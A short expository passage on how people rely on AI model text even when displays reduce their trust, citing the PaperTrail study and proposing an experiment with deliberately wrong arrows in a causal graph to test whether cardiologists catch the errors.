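Greater suspicion doesn't always make people rely less on a model's text. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a display that linked each claim in a model's text to evidence in scientific papers and marked unsupported claims. The researchers trusted the model less than when they had ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when they edited it. They had limited time, and some found the display cluttered.

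The best argument for a graph is still that it gives critics definite claims to dispute. The maths study and the hard word puzzles both support this to some extent. Students with the graph more often found the exact step that was wrong, and the map helped people override bad reasoning in the puzzles.

In both of those tasks, though, people had in front of them everything they needed to check the reasoning. The evidence about a causal graph is usually elsewhere, in trials or patient records, or would have to come from an experiment that nobody has run. An unsourced causal graph may therefore be closer to the visual puzzles, where a clear display made people faster but less accurate. Printing a sign (positive or negative), a source and the strongest objection beside each arrow would give readers more to check.

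To test whether that helps, researchers could add two wrong arrows to a graph like the clinic's and delete a correct one. They could then give one group of cardiologists the bare graph, another the graph with sources and objections, and a third the same claims as text, and count how many of the three mistakes each group found. Including some graphs without mistakes would show whether the cardiologists were finding errors or rejecting everything.
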